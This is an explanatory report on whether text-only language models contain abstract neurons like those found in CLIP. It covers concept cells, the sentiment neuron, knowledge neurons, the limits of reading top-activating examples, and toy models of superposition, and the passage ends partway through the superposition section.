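# Abstract neurons in text-only language models: why early searches found few and whether better searches find more

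## What are the abstract neurons in CLIP, and what question did they leave open?

An abstract neuron is a single unit of an artificial neural network that responds to one concept in very different forms, such as a photograph of a person, a caricature of them and their written name. The best-known examples come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported CLIP neurons for Spider-Man, the colour yellow, mental illness and Donald Trump, among many others. The paper did not study text-only models, which learn from text (including code) and never from images or sound. Whether those models contain similar neurons became an open question in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks. The answer depends largely on what counts as an abstract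 neuron.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The entries of a layer are its units. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is a unit whose output passes through its own nonlinear function. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the function:

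*a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the weights, *b* the constant and *a* the neuron's activation. A common choice of *f* keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. When *a* is large, the neuron "fires". Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does its task well. Nobody chooses what each neuron responds to, so researchers have to examine the trained network to discover that a neuron responds to spiders, for example.

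A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two main parts each, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few words earlier. The MLP layer then processes each position separately, and it contains the neurons that this report discusses in text-only models. Each neuron takes the vector *r* at a position and computes an activation, *f*(*w* · *r* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned and *f* is a nonlinear function. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the activation and adds the product to *r*, so it responds to one pattern in *r* and adds another. In a model that predicts the next token,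 attention lets the activation depend on all the text up to that position, but not on later text.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the passage is in French or that it concerns a wedding. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's neurons, *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + …, with fixed weights. A feature can correspond to a direction that combines hundreds of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The argument about text-only models is mostly about how often abstract concepts correspond to single neurons.

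### CLIP's training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP as two networks trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The team trained them on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and article names from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

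The task is matching. Each training step takes *N* pictures and their *N* captions and computes a similarity score *s*(*i*, *j*) for every picture *i* with every caption *j*. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a scale factor that the model learns. With *N* at 32,768, that makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. For each picture the penalty is

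−log [ exp *s*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*i*, *j*) ]

which is small when the true caption scores far above all the others. The same penalty applies in the other direction, from captions to pictures, and training lowers the average of the two. The team had first tried to make the model predict each caption word for word. That version learned to recognise standard image categories three times more slowly than a cruder one that predicted only which words occurred, in no particular order. Replacing the crude version's prediction task with matching brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency.

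CLIP's image encoder has to match images with captions, which are full of names, places, moods and running jokes. Goh and colleagues give the example of a photograph taken in a stadium, where writing a caption requires recognising the sport and perhaps the players. An ordinary image classifier of the time learned only to choose among a fixed list of object categories, often a thousand. A vision network trained to match captions therefore benefits more from recognising things that no particular arrangement of shapes defines.

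### The neurons in the last layer

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined, and concentrated on a mid-sized version called RN50x4. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in the picture, and one "neuron" means one such set of weights. They looked at the last convolutional layer, which has roughly 2,560 neurons. They collected each neuron's top-activating examples, the images in a dataset on which it fires most strongly. They also used optimisation to generate artificial images that make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and recorded which English words, drawn as pictures, made it fire.

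These neurons are called "multimodal" because they respond to written words as well as to pictures of things, but their only input is pixels. They respond to text because the vision network learned to read letters inside a picture, such as those on a shop sign or a cap. The captions go to a separate text encoder, whose neurons the team did not set out to study. They regarded the agreement between the two encoders as an expected result of the training, and so as less interesting. The most famous abstract neurons therefore belong to a vision network, and they give no direct evidence about a network that receives text directly.

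CLIP's Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, for comic-book drawings, and for the written word "spider". In contrast, Goh and colleagues show a face-detecting neuron from an older image classifier, Inception v1, which responds to faces in photographs but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's yellow neuron responds to the colour, and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Mental illness has no single visual counterpart, but the neuron that Goh and colleagues labelled "mental illness" fires for words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", for insults such as "psycho", and more weakly for images of drugs and for faces that look sad or stressed. Images of sports, exercise and music events produce its most negative values, measured before the nonlinear function cuts them off.

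The team studied the Trump neuron most closely. It was the only person neuron they found in every CLIP model they examined, and it responds to photographs, effigies and caricatures of Trump as well as to his campaign hats and slogans. The team collected about 650 images that made it fire by different amounts, then sorted them into categories by hand without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images that drove the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower levels, it also fired for associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activation below zero.

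The team sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated features, each understandable on its own. Nobody has yet made sense of the remaining 6%, which is three neurons. "Interpretable" means only that a person could tell what a neuron responds to. The same layer contains a neuron for words ending in "-ing" and another for silly facial expressions, and neither is abstract in the way the Trump neuron is. Nobody counted the abstract neurons separately, so the 76% can't be used to compare how common they are in CLIP and in language models.

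### The comparison with human concept cells

The work took its framing from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different versions of each subject that had drawn a response. They recorded 993 units, each of which was either one cell or a few that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those 132 responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across different views. Eight of the 132 also responded to the written name. One unit responded to photographs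 of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, images of her in a Catwoman costume and the letters of her name.

Neuroscientists now call these concept cells. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report that they also respond to spoken names. Other researchers have proposed that some of the cells track visual similarity between faces instead of identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a lenient response threshold, so many of the responses it counted could be false positives.

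In the 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each cell stands for one concept, and the warning applies equally to artificial networks. Some units responded to two different people. The experimenters also had time to show only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet they still found some that drove a cell. That would have been very lucky if every cell responded to exactly one of the many thousands of things a person knows, so each cell probably has several triggers, most of them untested. A search can also miss concept cells. The more recent *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 86 concept cells among 314 selective neurons, counting only those that responded to the written name as well as the picture, and notes that any of the silent units might have qualified if its preferred concept had been shown.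 A search that starts from a list of concepts can find only those concepts, but researchers can in principle escape this limit in an artificial network by recording every neuron on millions of inputs.

### What stayed open

Goh and colleagues thought the term "concept neuron" might lead people to read too much into their results. They preferred to compare the neurons to topic features, which are active for material on a subject and weaker towards the subject's edges. For example, a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast, and a Barack Obama neuron fires, less strongly, for Michelle Obama. This is looser than a concept in the philosophical sense, which something either falls under or does not.

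They also pointed out that the great majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often related ones. The Trump neuron, for example, contributes to representing Mike Pence. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, adds a case that was harder to explain this way. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. The city did not break down neatly into units for "California" and "city" either. They supposed that the information is encoded as a direction, or some more complicated shape, in the space of activations.

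Goh and colleagues attributed the abstraction to language. They expected word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words) and language models generally to learn abstract topics. When training forces a vision network's outputs to match a text network's, either the text side must lose these topics or the vision side must develop its own versions of them. They used the term "inverse grounding" for vision becoming more abstract through its connection to language. If they were right, text-only models should contain many abstract features.

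It is also plausible that text-only models have fewer such neurons. CLIP may have a single unit for Spider-Man because pictures, drawings and letters all have to lead to the same caption, and a model trained only on text has less to bring together. The article reports that the features seemed much the same in an earlier version of CLIP that learned to write captions word by word, so the matching task in particular was not the cause. But that version was trained on images too. The article also allows that similar neurons might exist undiscovered in models older than CLIP. None of this settles the question for text-only models, because the expectation about language concerned features, and a feature need not have its own neuron.

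Neel Nanda, who researches how language models work internally, listed the question as an open problem in a sequence of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The post on image models, *200 COP in MI*, describes CLIP's neurons as fascinating and abstract, and mentions ones for Halloween, anime and Catholicism. Problem 9.21, in the part of the list on language models, proposes looking for any of the more abstract neurons from the CLIP article, such as Christmas, sadness, teenager or Pokémon. Nanda suggested searching the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but warned of a decent chance that conceptual features occur only in much larger models, in which case the search "may be doomed". The problem is about neurons but the warning is about features, and a model can have a feature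 without having a single neuron for it.

### Three claims and four tests

When someone says that a language model "has" a concept such as Christmas, they may mean any of three things.

1. The model represents the concept: its internal activity differs, in a way one can recover, between text about Christmas and text about something else.
2. The concept has its own direction: some fixed weighted combination of a layer's units is high when the text concerns Christmas and low when it does not.
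3. A single neuron carries it: that combination has only one unit in it.

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below. For example, CLIP's behaviour shows that it represents San Francisco, and OpenAI conjectured that a direction represents the city, but the search for a San Francisco neuron found none. Somebody who looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that CLIP could not recognise San Francisco. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, is a theoretical reason to expect many such cases. So a failed search for neurons in GPT-2 XL would be evidence against the third claim for that model, but not against the other two. A probe (a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from a model's internal activity) can also be very accurate when no single neuron represents the concept.

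The CLIP results suggest four criteria for claiming that a single neuron represents a concept. The neuron should respond to the concept across surface forms, and to nothing else. Both should hold at all activation strengths, including weak ones. The model should also use the neuron.

In text, the "surface forms" of a concept are synonyms, descriptions that avoid the name, misspellings, other languages and perhaps code. They include photographs and drawings only if someone later connects the model to an image encoder, as researchers have done. A neuron that fires on the token "yellow" is little evidence of abstraction, because the input already identifies the token. An abstract yellow neuron would also fire on "the colour of a ripe lemon", the French "jaune" and #FFFF00 in a web page's source. How wide the range must be is a matter of judgement, and CLIP does not set an impossible standard.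 Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron that responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as "Thank you", but they found no case in which the model connected words in a non-Latin script with their meanings.

Checking that a neuron stays quiet when its concept is absent is harder than checking that it fires when the concept is present, because it takes a great deal of material without the concept. Some of CLIP's own neurons would fail a strict version of this test, since the Trump neuron also fires for Pence and the Spider-Man neuron for ordinary spiders. A fair version requires activation to fall as the material gets further from the concept and to be close to zero for unrelated material. This would still exclude the CLIP neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share a few letters but no topic. The opposite failure, a neuron that stays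 quiet when its concept is present, is easy to overlook. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that sorting images by activation strength shows how often a firing neuron is right but not how often it misses its concept, because the misses are lost among the huge number of inputs with activations near zero.

Strong activations are rare, and a neuron may respond to different things at lower activations. When the team sorted more than 400 images for one of CLIP's Africa neurons, the strongest activations went with flags, country names and other national symbols, while the much more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. Anyone who looked only at the top-activating examples would have missed this apparent response to ethnicity. This matters for language models, where top-activating examples are the easiest evidence to collect and often the only evidence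 available.

All of this evidence is correlational. To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activity and see how the output changes, which is called steering. Goh and colleagues did this for some of their emotion neurons. They gave CLIP a blank image, manually increased one neuron's activity, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. In their better-known demonstration, writing "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua made CLIP classify it as a pizza with 84% confidence. This is weaker evidence about any particular neuron, because a written word changes many neurons at once. A model may also use a neuron even when steering it has no visible effect. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, mention an image-generating network in which switching on the "door" neurons adds a door where one would make sense,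 but not in the middle of the sky.

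## How were early language models searched, and what was found?

Researchers found single units with clear meanings in text-only models several years before the work on CLIP. Most of these units tracked the layout of a text. One exception, which OpenAI found in 2017, tracks whether a review is favourable and is a serious candidate for an abstract neuron. Later searches of transformers found many neurons with recognisable patterns but few that resembled CLIP's. Those searches relied mostly on reading the few texts that made each neuron fire most strongly. This method can miss a broad concept even when a neuron responds to it thousands of times.

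### Cells for quotation marks and line lengths

Before transformers became standard, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one symbol at a time. An LSTM has a list of memory cells, and after each symbol it updates the value *c* of every cell:

*c* ← *f* · *c* + *i* · *g*

Here *g* is new content between −1 and 1, and *f* and *i* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the latest symbol and its own previous output. When *f* is close to 1 and *i* is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. The rest of the network receives that value through a nonlinear function, tanh(*c*), so a cell is a neuron in the general sense, although it is not in an MLP layer.

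Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured the text by the value of each cell and looked for cells that followed a visible pattern. One cell's value starts high at the beginning of a line and falls with each character until the next line. Others switch on inside quotation marks, comments or the conditions of "if" statements, or increase in value as code becomes more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters, so the network had probably learned the rule from shorter quotations and applied it to longer ones.

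The quotation cell is general in one way, because it is active regardless of what the quoted words mean. But it tracks punctuation, since a single character marks where a quotation starts and ends, and that is much less abstract than a concept such as Christmas. Karpathy and colleagues also showed selected examples without counting how many cells had a clear pattern. A visual tool, *LSTMVis* (2016), later made the search easier for anyone who already had a hypothesis. The user selects a phrase and sees which cells are active across it. On an artificial language of nested brackets, selecting a passage at the fourth level of nesting brought up several cells that were active across it.

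### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, without labels showing which reviews were positive. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

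The team then used the values of all 4,096 units at the end of a review as input to a simple classifier, which computes a weighted sum

*s* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*a*₁ + *β*₂*a*₂ + … + *β*₄₀₉₆*a*₄₀₉₆

and calls the review positive if *s* is above zero. They fitted the weights to labelled examples with a penalty proportional to |*β*₁| + |*β*₂| + …, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. When they checked which units contributed most, one turned out to track sentiment by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly. The classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so the other 4,095 units added about half a percentage point. The best system of the time, which had also learned from labelled film reviews, reached 94.09%.

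This was an apparent abstract neuron in a text-only model, four years before the CLIP article. How well does it meet the four criteria that the CLIP results suggest?

The sentiment neuron responds to many different wordings, at least within one genre. The network was trained on product reviews, but the same neuron also separated positive from negative film reviews, and its value rises and falls with the tone of a review as the network processes the text. There is less evidence outside reviews. Radford and colleagues found that the network as a whole had no clear advantage on a broader test of opinion polarity and did poorly at judging whether picture descriptions meant the same thing. They did not report testing the neuron on other languages.

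The 2017 paper contains no test of the unit on text without sentiment, such as an instruction manual, so it is unknown whether the unit responds to anything else.

There is better evidence about this unit's weak activations than about those of most neurons that researchers have described since. The team plotted the unit's final value across the IMDB reviews, not just the most extreme ones, and found two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The unit's 7.7% error rate also includes mistakes in both directions, which can't be measured from a list of top-activating examples.

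The network uses the unit. When the team held its value at +1, the network generated reviews praising trousers and a hammock. At −1, it generated complaints about broken or badly fitting goods. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training set had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

A text-only model can devote a single neuron to a fairly abstract property, but that doesn't mean such neurons are common. Sentiment affects almost every sentence of a product review, and Radford and colleagues suggested that it may help a great deal in predicting the text. They also suspected that the LSTM's design helped produce the sentiment neuron, because its gates multiply each cell separately, which may make the network more likely to store one property in one cell.

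### Patterns in the MLP layers

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared each neuron in a transformer's MLP layers (also called feed-forward layers) to an entry in a lookup table. The neuron's input weights are the key, which matches certain texts, and its output vector is the value, which the neuron adds when the key matches. Researchers still use this comparison, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

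Their model was trained on Wikipedia articles and had 65,536 neurons, 4,096 in each of 16 layers. The team sampled ten neurons from each layer and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activation and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The student labelled a pattern "shallow" if it concerned particular words and "semantic" if it concerned a topic or meaning.

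The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. For example, a neuron in the first layer fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron fired on text about television programmes and another on prefixes ending in a time range. One neuron in layer 6 combined both kinds of pattern, firing on "base" or "bases" in military contexts. To check the results without relying on human judgement, the team deleted the last token from the 50 prefixes that most activated each of 1,600 neurons. This changed activations less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on the final word.

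The television neuron resembles the topic neurons in CLIP, and it suggests searching the middle and upper layers for others like it. But the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests either that many neurons are polysemantic or that the students were splitting one broad pattern into several narrow ones. The neurons also work in large groups, with between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons active on a typical prefix. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output was not the top word for any single neuron in the layer.

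### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from facts and looked for the neurons behind them. They studied BERT, a text-only transformer from Google that learned to fill in missing words, in a version with 36,864 MLP neurons. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each neuron by

score = *ā* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αā*) d*α*

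where *ā* is the neuron's actual activation, *P*(*a*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to *a*, and *P*′ is the rate at which that probability changes. Because only one neuron varies, the integral equals *P*(*ā*) − *P*(0), the amount of probability that disappears if the neuron falls silent. The team approximated it in 20 steps. They then kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded sentences about the same fact.

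This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and unrelated facts shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the team rewrote the output vectors to change a fact, the new answer became the model's most probable answer in 34.4% of cases.

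The average of about four neurons per fact largely reflects the team's selection threshold, which they adjusted until the average lay between two and five. They also chose neurons whose silencing lowers the probability of the answer, so silencing them was bound to lower it somewhat. Their test on web text is more independent. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both parts of a fact, against 0.019 on passages that mentioned only its subject. However, the two passages that most strongly activated the neurons for Dublin both contain the words "capital and largest city of Ireland", so they are poor evidence that the neurons respond to the fact regardless of wording.

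In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that were not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that calling this knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification". Silencing the neurons also flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical predictions.

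This is strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons contain a fact. It is weaker evidence against neurons with general meanings, since the plural neuron affected a whole class of words even though the search that found it used only four. If anything, the plural neuron is a small example of a neuron with a general grammatical meaning. Neither team looked for neurons that respond to a topic.

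### The standard search

By 2022, the usual way to find out what a neuron in a language model responds to was close to the procedure of Geva and colleagues:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and compute each neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the 20 or so tokens with the highest activations, along with the text around them.
3. Read these texts and look for something they have in common.
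4. Name the pattern and take it as what the neuron responds to.

Researchers kept only the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, because a model with 65,536 neurons produces more than 65 billion activations on a million tokens, far more than anyone can read. They read those texts and named the pattern they shared, work that language models later took over. A careful researcher would then write new texts with and without the pattern and check whether the neuron's activation changed with it, but many studies skipped this test.

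Researchers who study image models can fill some of the gaps with artificial pictures. They adjust the pixels in small steps to make a neuron fire harder, as Goh and colleagues did for CLIP. Chris Olah, who worked on the CLIP article, explained the advantage in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Everything in the artificial picture is there because it made the neuron fire, whereas a photograph that makes the neuron fire also contains many things that just happen to be there.

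Optimizing an artificial input is harder for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly redder but there is no token a small step away from "dog" in the direction of "wolf". One workaround forces the input to settle on real words, which greatly restricts the search. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) instead let the input be any vector. For each of 924 units in BERT, it compared the highest activation from an artificial input with the highest from any of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. The averages were 42.5 for artificial inputs and 1.3 for vocabulary entries. But the artificial inputs did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, which is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit".

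Baeumel and colleagues took this as a warning against explaining a neuron by the words that activate it. The comparison puts real text at some disadvantage, because each input was a single word, and a unit that responds to a topic may need a sentence. The units were also entries in each block's output vector, not MLP neurons. Still, the method that produces a recognisable picture for an image neuron produces a vector that nobody can read for a unit in a language model.

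The other weakness is that people tend to search for what they expect. In the same interview, Olah said that about 5% of CLIP's last layer concerns geography, and that he would not have guessed this "in a hundred years". That would be around 130 neurons. Olah warned against guessing what is in a network and then looking for it, but much of the early work on text did this. Researchers found the sentiment neuron using sentiment labels and the knowledge neurons using a prepared list of facts. Even Nanda's suggestion to look for Christmas or Pokémon in GPT-2 XL takes its concepts from an image model. Ranking texts by activation partly avoids the problem because it needs no list of concepts, but a reader still has to recognise what the top texts have in common. A shared topic is easy to recognise, but if the texts share a property that helps predict the next word and has no name in English, they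 will probably look unrelated.

### The interpretability illusion

Even when the texts that most activate a unit share a clear pattern, the pattern may come from the collection searched rather than from the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from novels. On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one collection would have described the unit confidently, but the description would have depended on the collection.

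To find out how common this was, the team showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for one of 25 randomly picked units. Others contained the top ten for one of 33 random directions, which combine all the units with arbitrary weights. The remaining sets were drawn at random from the collections.

| What the ten sentences were | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
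|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single unit | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest ten in one have little to do with the furthest ten in another. Some directions did have a more consistent meaning. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation of unit 275 rose. But a reader can't distinguish such cases from the illusion by looking at only ten sentences.

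The result for random directions may not apply to MLP neurons. The units in this study were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of each sentence. These entries are not hidden units with their own nonlinear function, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to be more meaningful than a mixture of them. However, the study also found that at least one annotator often saw a pattern in ten random sentences, and this problem does extend to research on MLP neurons. Geva and colleagues assumed that a pattern in three of 25 texts would be unlikely to arise by chance, and had one person read each neuron's texts, so some of their 3.6 patterns per neuron are probably accidental. A pattern that covers most of the 25 texts is much harder to attribute to chance.

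One remedy is to search a more varied collection of texts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) searches The Pile, a large mixture of sources, and reports that each neuron's top texts came from at least two of those sources. The paper also argues that the neurons it studies, which each promote one particular next token, are less prone to the illusion than general neurons. It leaves activations below a neuron's maximum range to future work, and a more varied collection does not help with those.

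### What the top 20 texts leave out

Suppose a model reads a million tokens. A broad concept, such as weddings, raises one neuron's activation to 4 on 1,000 of those tokens. A single phrase, perhaps a line from a standard legal notice, raises the same neuron's activation to 9 on 30 tokens. Its activation is zero on all the other tokens.

The top 20 texts all contain the phrase, because its 30 tokens reach an activation of 9, while the 1,000 wedding tokens reach only 4. A searcher would call it a neuron for a legal notice, and that description would fit all 20 texts. Yet weddings cause 1,000 of the neuron's 1,030 firings, or 97%. The neuron's output is proportional to its activation, so weddings also account for most of what it adds to the model's computation, with 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 against 9 × 30 = 270 for the phrase.

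More text makes the problem worse. With ten million tokens of the same kind, the phrase would appear 300 times, and someone who read the top 200 texts would still see no weddings. Reading 20 firings at random would show the concept but miss the phrase more than half the time (1,000/1,030 to the 20th power is about 0.55). A searcher needs samples from several ranges of activation to find both. In a collection without legal notices, the top 20 texts would all be about weddings, which can create an illusion like the one in BERT.

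The numbers in the example above are invented, but researchers did read only a small fraction of the texts that activated each neuron. In the model of Geva and colleagues, the average neuron was active on at least a tenth of all prefixes. The training text had about 100 million tokens, so each neuron would have fired roughly ten million times, and a student read 25 of those cases. Reading only the strongest activations can hide an abstract concept, but it can also make a concept look cleaner than it is, as with CLIP's Africa neuron, whose weaker activations fit the concept less well. So a list of top texts can't show whether a neuron is abstract.

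Many newer models are harder still to search because their neurons multiply two quantities. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe such a neuron as computing Swish(*g*) × *u*, where *g* and *u* are different weighted sums of the input and Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Each sum can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open text-only model. The neuron's output vector promotes the word "again". The texts with the strongest activations, where both sums are positive, show no obvious pattern. When both sums are negative, which happens about 17% of the time, the top texts are mostly places where "again" is a likely next word. Two negative sums also give a positive product, but it is small, so these texts would never appear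 in an ordinary list of the 20 strongest activations.

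## Why might a concept have no neuron of its own?

A concept may have no neuron of its own because the model represents more concepts than the layer has neurons. The concepts then share neurons, and each is represented by a direction that combines several neurons. This is superposition, the most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. Researchers have demonstrated it in very small networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic in other ways, and it is unclear how much each contributes.

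### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks that were small enough to understand completely. The input is a list *x* of *n* artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

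*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column *W*ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i* in the smaller space. *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. In a language model, the importance of a feature would be how much it helps to predict the next token.

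Without the ReLU, the loss depends on two sums:

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The left sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it is zero if every *W*ᵢ has length 1. The right sum is the loss from interference, which arises when two directions overlap and one feature looks slightly like another. In this linear version, representing more than *m* features never lowers the total loss. The ReLU changes this, because an overlap that makes a wrong feature negative adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative constant in *b* can also cancel small positive overlaps.

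The smallest example has two features and one number to store them in. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculated the expected error when each feature is active (1) with probability *p* and inactive (0) otherwise. Dropping a feature gives an error of *p*, because the network is wrong whenever that feature is active. Storing both gives an error of 2*p*², because the network is wrong only when both features are active and cancel out, and then it misses both. Storing both is better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is active 1% of the time, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

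Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size, varying how rare the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. Each network either ignored the second feature, stored it in the same dimension as the first, or gave it the dimension to itself, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. They then tried 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in shared dimensions, starting with the less important ones.

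A related model, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), divides a limited number of dimensions among features, giving each between zero and one. Many features receive either nothing or a full dimension, depending on their importance. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing a dimension is worthwhile in this model only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much it varies through rare extremes, is above 3. If a feature is active with probability *p*, taking the values +1 and −1 equally often, and is otherwise 0, its kurtosis is 1/*p*. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the feature is active less than a third of the time.

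A concept is therefore most likely to have a dimension to itself if it is common and very useful for the task. Sentiment in product reviews is both, which may be why the network trained on Amazon reviews had a sentiment neuron. Christmas is much rarer in ordinary text and helps with fewer predictions.

### Five features in two dimensions

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it represented all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

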